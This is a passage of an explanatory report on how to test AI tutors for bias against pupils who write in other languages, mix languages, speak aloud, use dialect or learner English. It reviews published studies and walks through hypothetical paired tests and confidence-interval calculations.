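An obvious improvement is to start with questions that people wrote in the pupils' language. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and professional exams. Native speakers checked the questions, and GPT-5.5 translated them into English.

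They also tested much newer models than Gupta and colleagues did. These are average scores on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those in maths and physics.

| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.1% | 69.7% |
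| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% |

The three commercial models at the top did slightly better in the original languages than in English. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the language gap has gone, because translation errors now lower the English scores, just as they lowered the Telugu scores in the earlier study. The questions also test knowledge rather than teaching.

Anyone can download the three models at the bottom of the table. They did better in English even though the English version was the translation, so their weakness in other languages is probably real and may be larger than the table shows. This matters if a developer picks a small model to save money or to keep pupils' data on its own computers.

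Rankings also change from language to language. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant. The four commercial models in the study scored an average of 14.5 percentage points lower on regional facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones. A test based on the local curriculum is therefore necessary for a history tutor, but may not be for a maths tutor.

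In a fairer test, local teachers would write half the items in Telugu and half in English, and bilingual teachers would translate each half into the other language, so that translation problems affect both languages. The items should include whole conversations, because *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) recommends checking whether a tutor's diagnosis, step-by-step help and withholding of answers persist when the language changes.

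Bilingual teachers should also mark the replies. Developers often use an LLM as the judge because it's cheap, but *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that most research on such judges is about English and that it's still unclear how to extend the method to languages with little training text. A judge that is weak in Telugu could miss the failures the test is meant to find.

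Some tutors translate the pupil's question before answering it. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) describes one built on GPT-4 that takes questions in Mandarin and answers in both Mandarin and English. Its developers assessed the translation separately from the answers, which helps show whether a failure starts in the translation or in the answer.

### Pupils who mix languages

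Bilingual pupils often mix their languages. A pupil might write "Evaporation ante water gas ga maradam", which is Telugu and English in Roman letters for "Evaporation means water turning into gas". A tutor could pass separate tests in English and Telugu even if neither test included a sentence like this.

Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, tested 19 models on English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, all in Roman letters. They took English versions of 700 items from seven tasks, including maths problems and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and made a light, medium and heavy mix of each in all four languages, for 8,400 mixed-language items. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% on the English versions, 63.4% on the light mix and 61.2% on the heavy mix. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4% to 56.2% and then 54.1%. For both models, most of the drop came with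 the light mix, so even a few Hindi words in a pupil's question may make a tutor less reliable.

The models were also instructed to reply in the language and script of the input, but Opus 4.6 reverted mainly to English in about 36% of replies and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 45%. A correct reply in English may be no use to a pupil who mixes languages because their English is weak. Giving the models three examples raised accuracy by 7–8%, mostly by getting the replies into the right form, but hardly changed the gap between mixed language and English.

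These figures need some caution. Three of the downloadable models, from two companies, have identical scores throughout the results tables, which suggests a mistake. Telugu isn't included. The main comparison is between English and mixed text, so it doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of Hindi or Roman spelling. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, found that three models produced made-up facts substantially more often in both Hindi and mixed Hindi-English than in English. Mixing may therefore account for only part of the drop.

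Test results can also depend on where the mixed text comes from. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, used LLMs to turn English factual questions into 16 kinds of mixed text. Performance fell by about 11% on average across the models tested, which were mostly downloadable. The models did slightly better on sentences that kept English grammar, but native speakers found sentences with the other language's grammar more natural. A developer who makes test items by dropping Telugu words into English sentences may therefore overestimate how well the tutor works, so real pupils' writing is a better source.

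### Pupils who speak to the tutor

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) gives as

word error rate = (substituted + inserted + deleted words) / total words × 100

Suppose a pupil says, "The water evaporates because the fast particles leave the surface." If the software hears "last" instead of "fast", the error rate is only 10%, but the transcript loses the pupil's scientific explanation. Dropping "the" twice would raise the error rate to 20% without losing anything important. *Beyond WER* (2026) points out that few studies of accented speech count how many key names and terms are transcribed correctly, although these carry most of the meaning in what learners say.

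In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested current speech recognition systems on seven online sessions in which English speakers were learning Spanish. The most accurate system, Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, had a word error rate of 15.6% overall, 12.8% for the instructors and 22.9% for the learners. The rate was 14.1% for turns entirely in Spanish and 20.4% for turns that mixed Spanish and English. Zoom's automatic captions got more than half of the learners' words wrong.

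Results were even worse for English-only turns than for mixed ones, at 22.9% with Muse, although English was the learners' first language. One likely reason is that the English came in short bursts in lessons held mostly in Spanish. If so, a system's good score on ordinary English speech wouldn't predict how well it handles a pupil who switches to English for one sentence.

Kellert and colleagues also trained an open model called MOSS further on 15.6 hours of corrected recordings from similar lessons. Its error rate on learners' speech fell from 38.8% to 24.0%. Adding larger collections of bilingual conversation or learner speech from outside these lessons gave no further improvement.

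Speech software with a low error rate can still be unsuitable for a language tutor, because it sometimes corrects a learner's grammar while transcribing it, so the LLM never receives the mistake it should be helping with. The test has to compare the transcript with the pupil's exact words, including any mistakes.

Kellert and colleagues studied university-level learners, and children are usually harder to transcribe. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates in preschool recordings of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. In recordings from American homes, the rates for children ran from 21% to 111%. Rates can exceed 100% because words the software invents count as errors. Rates for teenagers probably fall between those for young children and adults. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource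 Indian Schools* (2026) reports that recognition gets worse with non-native accents and with speech that mixes Hindi and English. One pupil may be young, have a non-native accent and mix languages, so the developer needs recordings of pupils like those who will use the tutor.

### A test procedure

A developer or education authority could test a tutor in this order:

1. Ask schools which languages their pupils use and how they use them: in which script, mixed with English or not, typed or spoken. List the jobs the tutor will do in each.
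2. Record exactly what is under test, including the model version, the hidden instructions and their language, the teacher's settings and any speech software.
3. Have teachers who know the language write answers that pupils might give, both right and wrong, starting half of them in each language. Collect mixed-language answers from real pupils, with permission.
4. Have a second bilingual teacher check that every version of an item means the same thing, is equally difficult and sounds like a pupil. Rewrite or drop the items that fail.
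5. Give the tutor all the versions. This is a paired test, in which the content stays the same and only the form changes. Include conversations where the pupil asks for the answer.
6. Have bilingual teachers mark the replies. If an LLM does some of the marking, check it against theirs in each language separately.
7. Report each language and task on its own, and repeat the test when anything recorded in step 2 changes.

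Suppose the developer of the hypothetical science tutor does this with 200 answers. For the last two rows, pupils say the mixed answers aloud, and a teacher types out exactly what they said.

| Form of the answers | Wrong judgements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, typed | 10 | 5% |
| Telugu, typed in Telugu script | 24 | 12% |
| Telugu, typed in Roman letters | 36 | 18% |
| Telugu and English mixed, typed in Roman letters | 40 | 20% |
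| Mixed, spoken to the tutor | 64 | 32% |
| Mixed, from the teacher's transcript | 42 | 21% |

The tutor's error rate is 7 percentage points higher in Telugu than in English, and typing the Telugu in Roman letters adds another 6. Mixing in English adds only 2, a difference of four answers that could easily be chance. The tutor misjudges 32% of the spoken answers but 21% of the same answers when it gets the teacher's transcript, so the speech software accounts for about 11 points. The developer might replace that software first, but the tutor would still misjudge about one in five mixed answers with perfect transcripts.

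## Testing a tutor on nonstandard phrasing, dialect and learner English

A tutor can also misread a pupil who writes entirely in English. Testing for this is easier than comparing languages because nobody has to translate the answers, but the tester still has to separate the wording from the science. A pupil may express a correct idea in unexpected words, dialect or learner English, or a wrong one in fluent academic prose.

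### One science answer in several forms

Suppose the hypothetical science tutor asks why a puddle dries up on a cool day, even though the water never boils. The teacher's model answer is "Some particles at the surface have enough energy to escape into the air."

| Kind of answer | What the pupil writes | What a poor tutor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unexpected words | "The quickest bits of water on top break loose and drift off, a few at a time." | Mark it wrong because it doesn't mention particles or energy |
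| Correct, dialect | "Them particles on top what's got the most energy gets out into the air." | Correct the grammar and never confirm the science |
| Correct, learner English | "Particle on surface is having enough energy, so it is going out to air." | Explain evaporation again from the beginning |
| Wrong, academic prose | "Particles at the surface absorb enough energy to split into hydrogen and oxygen, which escape into the air." | Accept it because it resembles the model answer |

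The wrong answer shares most of its words with the model answer and the one about "quickest bits" shares almost none, so software that only counted shared words would rank them the wrong way round. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) makes the same general point about relying on surface similarity. An LLM can compare meanings, so it should do better, but that needs testing.

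If the tutor rejects a correct answer, the pupil sits through an explanation of something they already know, and the teacher wrongly concludes that they don't know it. If it accepts a wrong answer, the pupil keeps the misconception and the teacher doesn't find out about it. A test needs wrong answers as well as right ones, since a tutor that accepted everything would get full marks on a set of correct answers.

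### How well LLMs mark short answers

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked American schoolchildren's answers to the same ten questions. Five questions were about science and five were about reading passages. Each result gives the agreement between a model and human markers as a quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

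Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one.

The models agreed with human markers less on the reading questions than on the science questions. Hardy attributes this to how much each question depends on meaning rather than on matching facts or keywords. GPT-style models agreed with humans less than older types of language model did. Hardy found no relation between how consistently humans marked a question and how well the models marked it, so a developer can't identify the questions that models mark poorly by asking teachers which ones are hard to mark.

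One reading question asked for a character trait of a girl called Rose. Human markers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.968, but GPT-4's kappa was 0.495. Some children had answered that Rose was "frustrated", which is a passing emotion, or "caring for her sister", which is an action, and models often accepted these as traits. In Hardy's own small trials, giving the models more detailed instructions and the whole passage made little difference. As with the hydrogen and oxygen answer, the models accepted words that looked right but didn't answer the question.

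The evidence on pupils' wording is less direct. Young children often spell words as they sound, and the model's tokenizer splits these spellings into tokens that are rare in its training data. Hardy's meta-analysis found signs that models with a medium-sized token vocabulary do best, which is consistent with unusual spelling causing trouble. But it didn't compare the same answer in two wordings, and Hardy says to trust the direction of its effects, not their size. The best prompted GPT results it mentions came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, both now old.

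Published results may also be too favourable. Of 75 papers that tested such models on these questions, 65 failed Hardy's criteria because they used a different measure, left out some of the questions, or both. A developer who reports only an average over convenient questions does much the same thing.

### English learners and the training data

A developer might try to fix bad marking of English learners by adding more of their answers to the training data. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the mix of answers in the training data matters. The study used 21 written questions from California's science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, with each answer marked 0, 1 or 2. For every question, the researchers trained four versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that can classify text but can't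 hold a conversation. One version learned from English learners' answers, one from other pupils' answers, one from an equal mix, and one from the natural mix, in which about 15% of pupils were English learners. All four training sets for a question were the same size.

The composition mattered on the ten questions with only about 200 answers from English learners. The gap in the table is how far English learners' average mark fell below other pupils'. All figures are medians over the ten questions.

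| Who marked the answers | Accuracy | Gap in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | | 0.49 |
| BERT, natural mix | 76.1% | 0.47 |
| BERT, equal mix | 76.4% | 0.37 |
| BERT, English learners only | 53.9% | 0.14 |
| BERT, other pupils only | 74.3% | 0.43 |

The gap shrinks with more answers from English learners, but that doesn't necessarily mean the marking is fairer. The model with the smallest gap was wrong nearly half the time, and a model that gave every pupil the same mark would have no gap. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a smaller gap means less bias or just lower marks for everyone else.

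On the questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, none of the models' gaps differed significantly from the human one. Guo and colleagues conclude that AI marking doesn't add bias when there is enough training data. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because only five questions had about 1,000 such answers. With five questions, the statistical test they used can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so it couldn't have shown a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

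They also measured accuracy over all pupils together, so a model could misjudge many English learners without lowering the overall accuracy much. A model that reproduces the gap in the human marks also reproduces any bias in those marks.

The results are most useful to a developer who trains a separate marker for each question. A conversational tutor usually has to judge answers to questions it has no marked examples for. English learners and other pupils may also know different amounts of science, so a gap between their marks doesn't measure how much the wording contributed.

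### Questions written in dialect

Research on dialect mostly tests whether a model can answer a question written in dialect, not whether it can judge a pupil's answer. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had an LLM rewrite 4,183 questions in African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own consistent grammar. They then gave both versions to seven models. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

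| Subject | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 63.8% | 62.0% |

Some of the drop may come from the rewriting. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English, they found 93.7% equivalence in meaning, which is high, but the rewriting may still have damaged some questions.

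The models' explanations changed too. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for the standard questions and 48.5 for the dialect ones. Pupils who wrote in dialect would get simpler explanations without asking for them. That might help some of them, but it could also expose them to less of the academic vocabulary they need for an exam.

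Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, found much smaller effects. They rewrote questions in six varieties of English and tested three models. On science exam questions, GPT-4o mini scored 97.7% in standard American English, 97.0% in African American English and 96.1% in Singaporean English. On a harder general test, it scored 71.5%, 69.2% and 68.7%.

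Pan and colleagues also report drops of more than 20 percentage points, but only on questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Its score on those questions starts at 100%, so it can't go up. If a model's answers vary at all from one attempt to the next, repeating the questions word for word would also produce a "drop".

A few grammatical features caused much of the lost accuracy, including using "it" where standard English has "there" ("It's a lot of energy in the particles"), leaving out "is" or "are" ("She my teacher"), and using "y'all". On the questions where one of these features could occur, that feature alone accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy. A developer could therefore improve results for several dialects by training on a few features.

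### Why generated dialect can mislead

The two studies used different models and questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. They also produced their dialect text in different ways. Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to standard English. It turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying", for example. The program makes it easy to produce thousands of test items, but they may not resemble anything a pupil would write.

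Multi-VALUE's rules come from a database of spoken English, and people don't always write as they speak. It also uses uncommon features more often than speakers do, to stress-test models. It changes the grammar but doesn't add the spellings, typing mistakes and word choices found in real pupils' writing. According to Zhou and colleagues, text from an earlier program of this kind is often incoherent and hard to understand. A tutor may therefore fail on such text because it is badly written rather than because it is in dialect.

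Rules that rewrite sentences in a dialect can also change their scientific meaning. In African American English, "be" before a verb ending in "-ing" usually marks something that happens regularly. If a careless rule turned "The water is boiling" into "The water be boiling", the sentence would mean that the water boils regularly, not that it is boiling now.

Generated dialect can exaggerate the problem or understate it, so a developer can't simply adjust the results to compensate. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did even worse on African American English written by people than on text from Multi-VALUE.

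Using an LLM to write the dialect makes it more fluent. African American English speakers gave the sentences from Zhou and colleagues' converter an average of about 8 out of 10 for realism. However, the evaluation involved only 12 people and a sample of 100 sentences, and the converter worked from a list of 11 grammatical features. Generated text like this is good for a quick early check, but a warning to schools should be based on pupils' own writing.

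### What happens when only the style changes

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing how a tutor judges pupils. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, split equally between maths, programming and essays. They made three more versions of each answer: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two models that anyone can download, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of ten. Both took marks off the altered essays despite instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or nonstandard English.

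| Change to the essay | Average marks lost, Llama | Average marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

In maths and programming, the only statistically significant penalty was in maths, where Qwen deducted 0.40 marks for non-native phrasing. This doesn't prove that maths marking is fair, because both models gave nearly full marks to most of the maths answers, and a lenient marker can look unbiased when all the answers are correct.

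A short science explanation falls between a maths solution and an essay, so neither result applies to it directly. The study is also small, and the researchers wrote all the answers themselves. An essay may become less persuasive when rewritten in slang, although the researchers instructed the models to ignore that.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got a more reassuring result with newer models. They tested a marking system based on GPT-5 models on 545 responses from 318 students, who had described how they would handle situations such as a conflict in a group project. The system checks each response for particular features, such as a way of resolving the conflict, then calculates a mark from 1 to 5. When the researchers randomly changed 30% of the characters, the average mark fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 40%, when much of the text was close to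 gibberish, it fell to 2.24. They report that the system was also generally robust to changes in reading level.

Random typing errors differ from dialect, and about 80% of these students described their English as native or equivalent. Walsh and Ivan also work for the company that developed the system. Still, the result suggests that a system that marks for specific ideas can ignore many surface errors. By contrast, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that an LLM marker was sensitive to synonyms, which is closer to the problem of "bits" and "particles". A developer who has tested a tutor only with misspelled answers therefore can't assume that it accepts unexpected words.

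### When a label changes the reply

A tutor may also treat the same answer differently because of a label attached to the pupil. The label might come from school records, a teacher's note or something the pupil says.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14). They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to comment on each essay as an English teacher would. They then asked for comments on the same essays with one sentence added about the student, saying for example that the student was an English learner, had a learning disability or was Black.

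When students were labelled as English learners, the models commented more on spelling, verbs and tenses and less on evidence, argument and reasoning. Tan and colleagues identified the 20 words most typical of these comments. These made up 4.9% of the words they counted without the label and 8.7% with it. The models used words such as "easier" and "shorter" more often for students labelled as having a learning disability. They gave students labelled as Black more praise and less criticism.

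Tan and colleagues chose the words behind the 78% because they were more common with the label, so their share was bound to rise. The researchers studied the wording of the comments and didn't measure marks or how much students learned from the feedback. The essays were identical, so the extra corrections weren't a response to extra mistakes, and they displaced comments on the argument. Some English learners would still welcome more help with verbs. When the researchers gave the models only a name associated with a particular race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

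Labels can also affect what a teacher receives. In July 2024, Hardy used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI assistant, to draft support plans for a hypothetical pupil who was struggling in maths and good at sports. Only the pupil's stated race and the spacing of the text changed between requests. Khanmigo recommended small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher in 81% of the plans for a white pupil, 43% for a Hispanic pupil and 28% for a Black pupil. Hardy generated only 69 plans and entered the pupil's race in a box meant for a disability, so these percentages don't describe normal use. A teacher who generated a single plan could not have noticed the pattern.

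Removing the label may not be enough, because a model can infer some of the same information from the writing. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used more than 25,000 student essays and found that GPT-4o could partly infer a writer's first-language background. Its marking errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them. This doesn't prove that the guess caused the larger errors, because the essays that were easiest to identify may also have had the most unusual English and been harder to mark.

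To separate the effects of wording and labels, a tester has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

### The paired test, step by step

A paired test gives the tutor the same science in two wordings. It's best to start with pupils' own nonstandard answers and write standard versions of them, because teachers can usually write convincing academic English but may not be able to do the same in dialect.

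1. **Collect real answers.** Ask schools for nonstandard answers from pupils like those who will use the tutor, with permission and without names. Include correct and incorrect science.
2. **Rewrite only the form.** A teacher puts each answer into the expected wording and keeps every idea, omission and mistake. "The quickest bits of water" can become "the fastest water particles". It shouldn't become "the particles with the most energy", because the pupil didn't mention energy.
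3. **Confirm the meaning.** Other teachers mark the science without knowing which version is the original, and no teacher marks both versions of the same answer. Somebody who knows the dialect, or has taught English learners, then compares the two. Fix or drop any pair whose meaning has changed.
4. **Give the tutor each version separately.** Start a new conversation every time, with the same question, settings and pupil record.
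5. **Repeat some answers unchanged.** This shows how often the tutor changes its judgement for no reason. In Hardy's Khanmigo experiment, adding a space or two to the text was enough to produce a different plan.
6. **Compare the judgements pair by pair.** Count the pairs in which the tutor gets only the nonstandard version wrong, and those in which it gets only the standard version wrong. Read the replies too, since a tutor may judge an answer correctly and then talk only about its grammar.

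The separate conversations in step 4 are important. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same intent in African American English and in standard English. The models generally rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the difference was usually larger when they were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average. Although the study used tweets rather than science answers, it shows that a tester who pastes both versions into one conversation could exaggerate the problem. If a tutor's job includes comparing pupils' answers with one another, the developer should test that separately.

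Suppose the developer of the hypothetical science tutor ends up with 200 pairs. A wrong judgement means rejecting correct science or accepting incorrect science.

| Pupil's original answer | Pairs | Wrong judgements, original | Wrong judgements, expected wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, dialect or informal | 50 | 14 (28%) | 1 (2%) |
| Correct, learner English | 50 | 30 (60%) | 1 (2%) |
| Correct, unusual explanation | 50 | 31 (62%) | 2 (4%) |
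| Incorrect science | 50 | 5 (10%) | 6 (12%) |
| All | 200 | 80 (40%) | 10 (5%) |

The tutor rejected 75 of 150 correct answers in the pupils' own wording, but only four of the same 150 in the expected wording. The science was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The tutor also accepted 12% of wrong answers written in academic prose, which isn't apparent from its overall error rate of 5%.

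The tutor misjudged only the original in 74 pairs, only the rewritten version in four, and both in six. The difference in error rates is (74 − 4) / 200, or 35 percentage points. The developer still has to calculate a confidence interval for it. Counting only the 74 pairs would have repeated the problem with the larger drops that Pan and colleagues report.

A school with many dialect speakers and few English learners would probably see a rate below 40%, so the developer should report each row separately.

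To test the label, the developer runs all 400 answers again with "English learner" added to the pupil's record.

| Answers | Wrong judgements, no label | Wrong judgements, "English learner" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wording | 10 (5%) | 12 (6%) |
| Nonstandard phrasing | 80 (40%) | 84 (42%) |

Nearly all of the problem comes from the wording. But the developer also reads the tutor's replies to the 150 correct answers in expected wording, and finds that it asked a further science question after 120 of them when the pupil had no label and after 75 when the pupil had one. Pupils with the label would get the same marks but fewer further science questions. The developer might remove the label and let the teacher choose specific help instead, such as shorter sentences or definitions of difficult words.

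### When academic wording is part of the lesson

A science teacher could object that pupils are supposed to learn the academic wording. An exam may require the word "evaporation", and a pupil who uses "heat" and "temperature" interchangeably may not understand the difference. A tutor that accepted any everyday phrase would neither teach the required word nor catch the misunderstanding.

That's true for some questions, so the marking criteria have to specify when the wording counts. For the puddle question, they might be:

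- **Idea, one mark:** the fastest or most energetic particles escape from the surface. Accept any wording that makes this clear, including dialect and learner English.
- **Term, one mark:** the pupil calls the process evaporation. Accept any recognisable spelling.

The "quickest bits" answer would get the mark for the idea but not the one for the term. The tutor should tell the pupil that the explanation is right and then teach the word. It should report the two marks to the teacher separately, because a teacher who sees only "one out of two" can't tell whether the pupil needs a lesson on how evaporation works or on the term.

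The paired test should compare the marks for the idea. If a rewritten answer adds the word "evaporation", it should get the extra mark for the term, and the resulting difference in total marks isn't a failure.

Whether nonstandard wording should affect a mark can depend on the subject. Walsh and Ivan point out that language tests often measure writing quality, whereas their own test was meant to ignore it. A student who writes "Particle is going out to air" might lose a mark in English but get full marks for the idea in science. A tutor that covers both subjects needs separate criteria for each.

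A tutor may not follow its criteria even when they are clear. Jadhav and colleagues explicitly told their models to ignore style, but the essays still lost marks. When Zhou and colleagues combined several instructions, including one about recognising dialect, GPT-4's accuracy gap between standard and African American English fell from 10.7 to 4.8 percentage points. The developer therefore has to run the paired test with the criteria that the tutor will use.

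Some everyday answers are also ambiguous. A pupil who writes "The water soaks into the air" might be describing evaporation or might imagine air as a kind of sponge. If teachers disagree about an answer like this, it doesn't belong in the main comparison, but the developer can use it in a separate test, which the tutor passes if it asks the pupil what they mean before marking the answer.

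## Deciding whether the results justify a warning

When a tutor does worse on one group of answers than on another, it may really be weaker there, or the difference may be due to chance. A developer who warns teachers about every difference will make the important warnings easy to miss, but waiting for certainty will leave pupils with a tutor that misreads their answers.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical science tutor has tried to improve how it handles dialect and learner English. The developer tests the new version on 240 answers from a new group of schools, each written by a different pupil. The tutor judges 184 of 200 answers in standard English correctly (92%) and 31 of 40 nonstandard ones (77.5%), a gap of 14.5 percentage points.

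### How precisely the test measures the gap

A different group of 40 pupils would have produced a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the result might be from the true rate. If the developer repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is the rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of answers), but it's unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that with 100 test items the formula's intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at extreme rates. If a tutor judged 20 out of 20 answers correctly, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty.

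They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson for right-or-wrong results after simulating many small AI tests. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of answers and *z* is 1.96, then

Wilson interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

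The science tutor got 20 out of 20 answers right. The estimated range for its true success rate is 84% to 100%, so it might still fail on nearly one answer in six.

| Answers | Judged correctly | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| Nonstandard | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62% to 88% |

The intervals overlap slightly, which might look like a reason to dismiss the gap. But for the two true rates to be equal, the tutor must have been lucky with the standard answers and unlucky with the nonstandard ones in the same test, which is less likely than either alone. The developer needs an interval for the difference itself. If *a* is the accuracy on *n*₁ standard answers and *b* the accuracy on *n*₂ nonstandard ones, then

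interval for the gap = (*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₁ + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*₂)

This comes to 14.5 ± 13.5, or about 1 to 28 points. There is evidence of a gap, but it could be trivial or affect more than a quarter of nonstandard answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula, too, gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. Newcombe's better method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives about 3 to 30 points, so the conclusion holds.

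### How many answers are enough

Quadrupling the nonstandard answers to 160, with the same accuracy (124 correct), would roughly halve the margin of error and narrow the interval to about 7 to 22 points. Doubling the standard answers to 400 would only reduce the margin from 13.5 points to 13.2. The developer should therefore spend the money on finding more pupils who write in nonstandard English, although their answers are harder to get.

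If the true gap is 14.5 points, a test with 40 nonstandard answers has only slightly more than an even chance of detecting it. With 160, the chance is about 97%. A developer who finds no clear gap with 40 answers therefore hasn't shown that the tutor is safe to use with those pupils. Calculating these chances before a test is called power analysis. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, suggests using it to check whether a test has enough items.

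The formulas also assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the 40 nonstandard answers came from ten pupils who wrote four each, with a correlation of 0.3 between the tutor's results on any two answers from the same pupil. They would carry about as much information as 21 independent answers, since 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 21. The interval for the gap would widen to between −4 and 33 points, so the developer could no longer rule out a gap of zero.

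A paired test needs a different formula, because the tutor judges the same content twice. Let *x* be the number of pairs in which the tutor gets only the nonstandard version wrong, and *y* the number in which it gets only the standard version wrong, out of *n* pairs. The interval for the gap is

(*x* − *y*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*) / *n*

For small tests, Arawjo recommends a variant by Bonett and Price that first adds 1 to *x*, 1 to *y* and 2 to *n*. In the earlier test of 200 pairs, the tutor got only the nonstandard version wrong in 74 pairs and only the standard version wrong in four. With these counts, the variant gives a gap of about 27 to 42 percentage points.

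More answers narrow the interval around a result, but a reworded prompt might still have shifted that result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard intervals ignore how much results vary with the wording of the prompt, the model's randomness setting and the choice of LLM to mark the replies. Repeating the test with a few reasonable variations of these would show how much the result changes.

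### False warnings from testing many conditions

Testing many conditions produces false alarms, as does searching for weak groups. A developer who tests 20 conditions at the 5% significance level will get one false alarm on average, even if the tutor has no gaps.

One remedy is to widen the intervals. Arawjo recommends the Šidák method, which for 20 conditions replaces each 95% interval with a 99.7% one, so that there is about a 95% chance that all 20 contain the true gaps. The multiplier in the formula rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the interval for nonstandard phrasing becomes −6 to 35 points, which includes zero and so is no longer evidence of a gap. With 160 nonstandard answers, the interval would be 3 to 26 points, which would still be evidence of one.

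This caution makes real differences harder to detect in small tests. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets, which makes 28 comparisons. The corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of repeated samples with 20 tickets, and in 97% with 80 tickets. A developer who corrects for dozens of conditions with only a few answers for each will therefore miss most of the real problems.

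The developer can test with fewer answers by deciding beforehand which few conditions matter most and correcting for multiple comparisons only among those. The developer can treat a gap under any other condition as tentative and test it again on new answers. If there is no real gap, the second test has at most a one in 20 chance of repeating the false alarm. A real gap will probably look smaller the second time, because the developer noticed it for being large.

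The science tutor's developer knew from earlier tests that nonstandard phrasing caused trouble. If the developer named nonstandard phrasing beforehand as the one main condition, the interval of 1 to 28 points remains valid.

### Whether teachers agree on what counts as a failure

Every figure so far depends on someone deciding which of the tutor's judgements were correct, and teachers don't always agree on this. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), people posing as students asked ChatGPT models for help with algebra, and two reviewers independently decided whether everything the model said was correct. For o1-preview, the first reviewer found 22 of 30 conversations fully correct and the second found 15, so the failure rate was 27% or 50% depending on the reviewer. Their counts for GPT-4o were closer, at 21 and 24.

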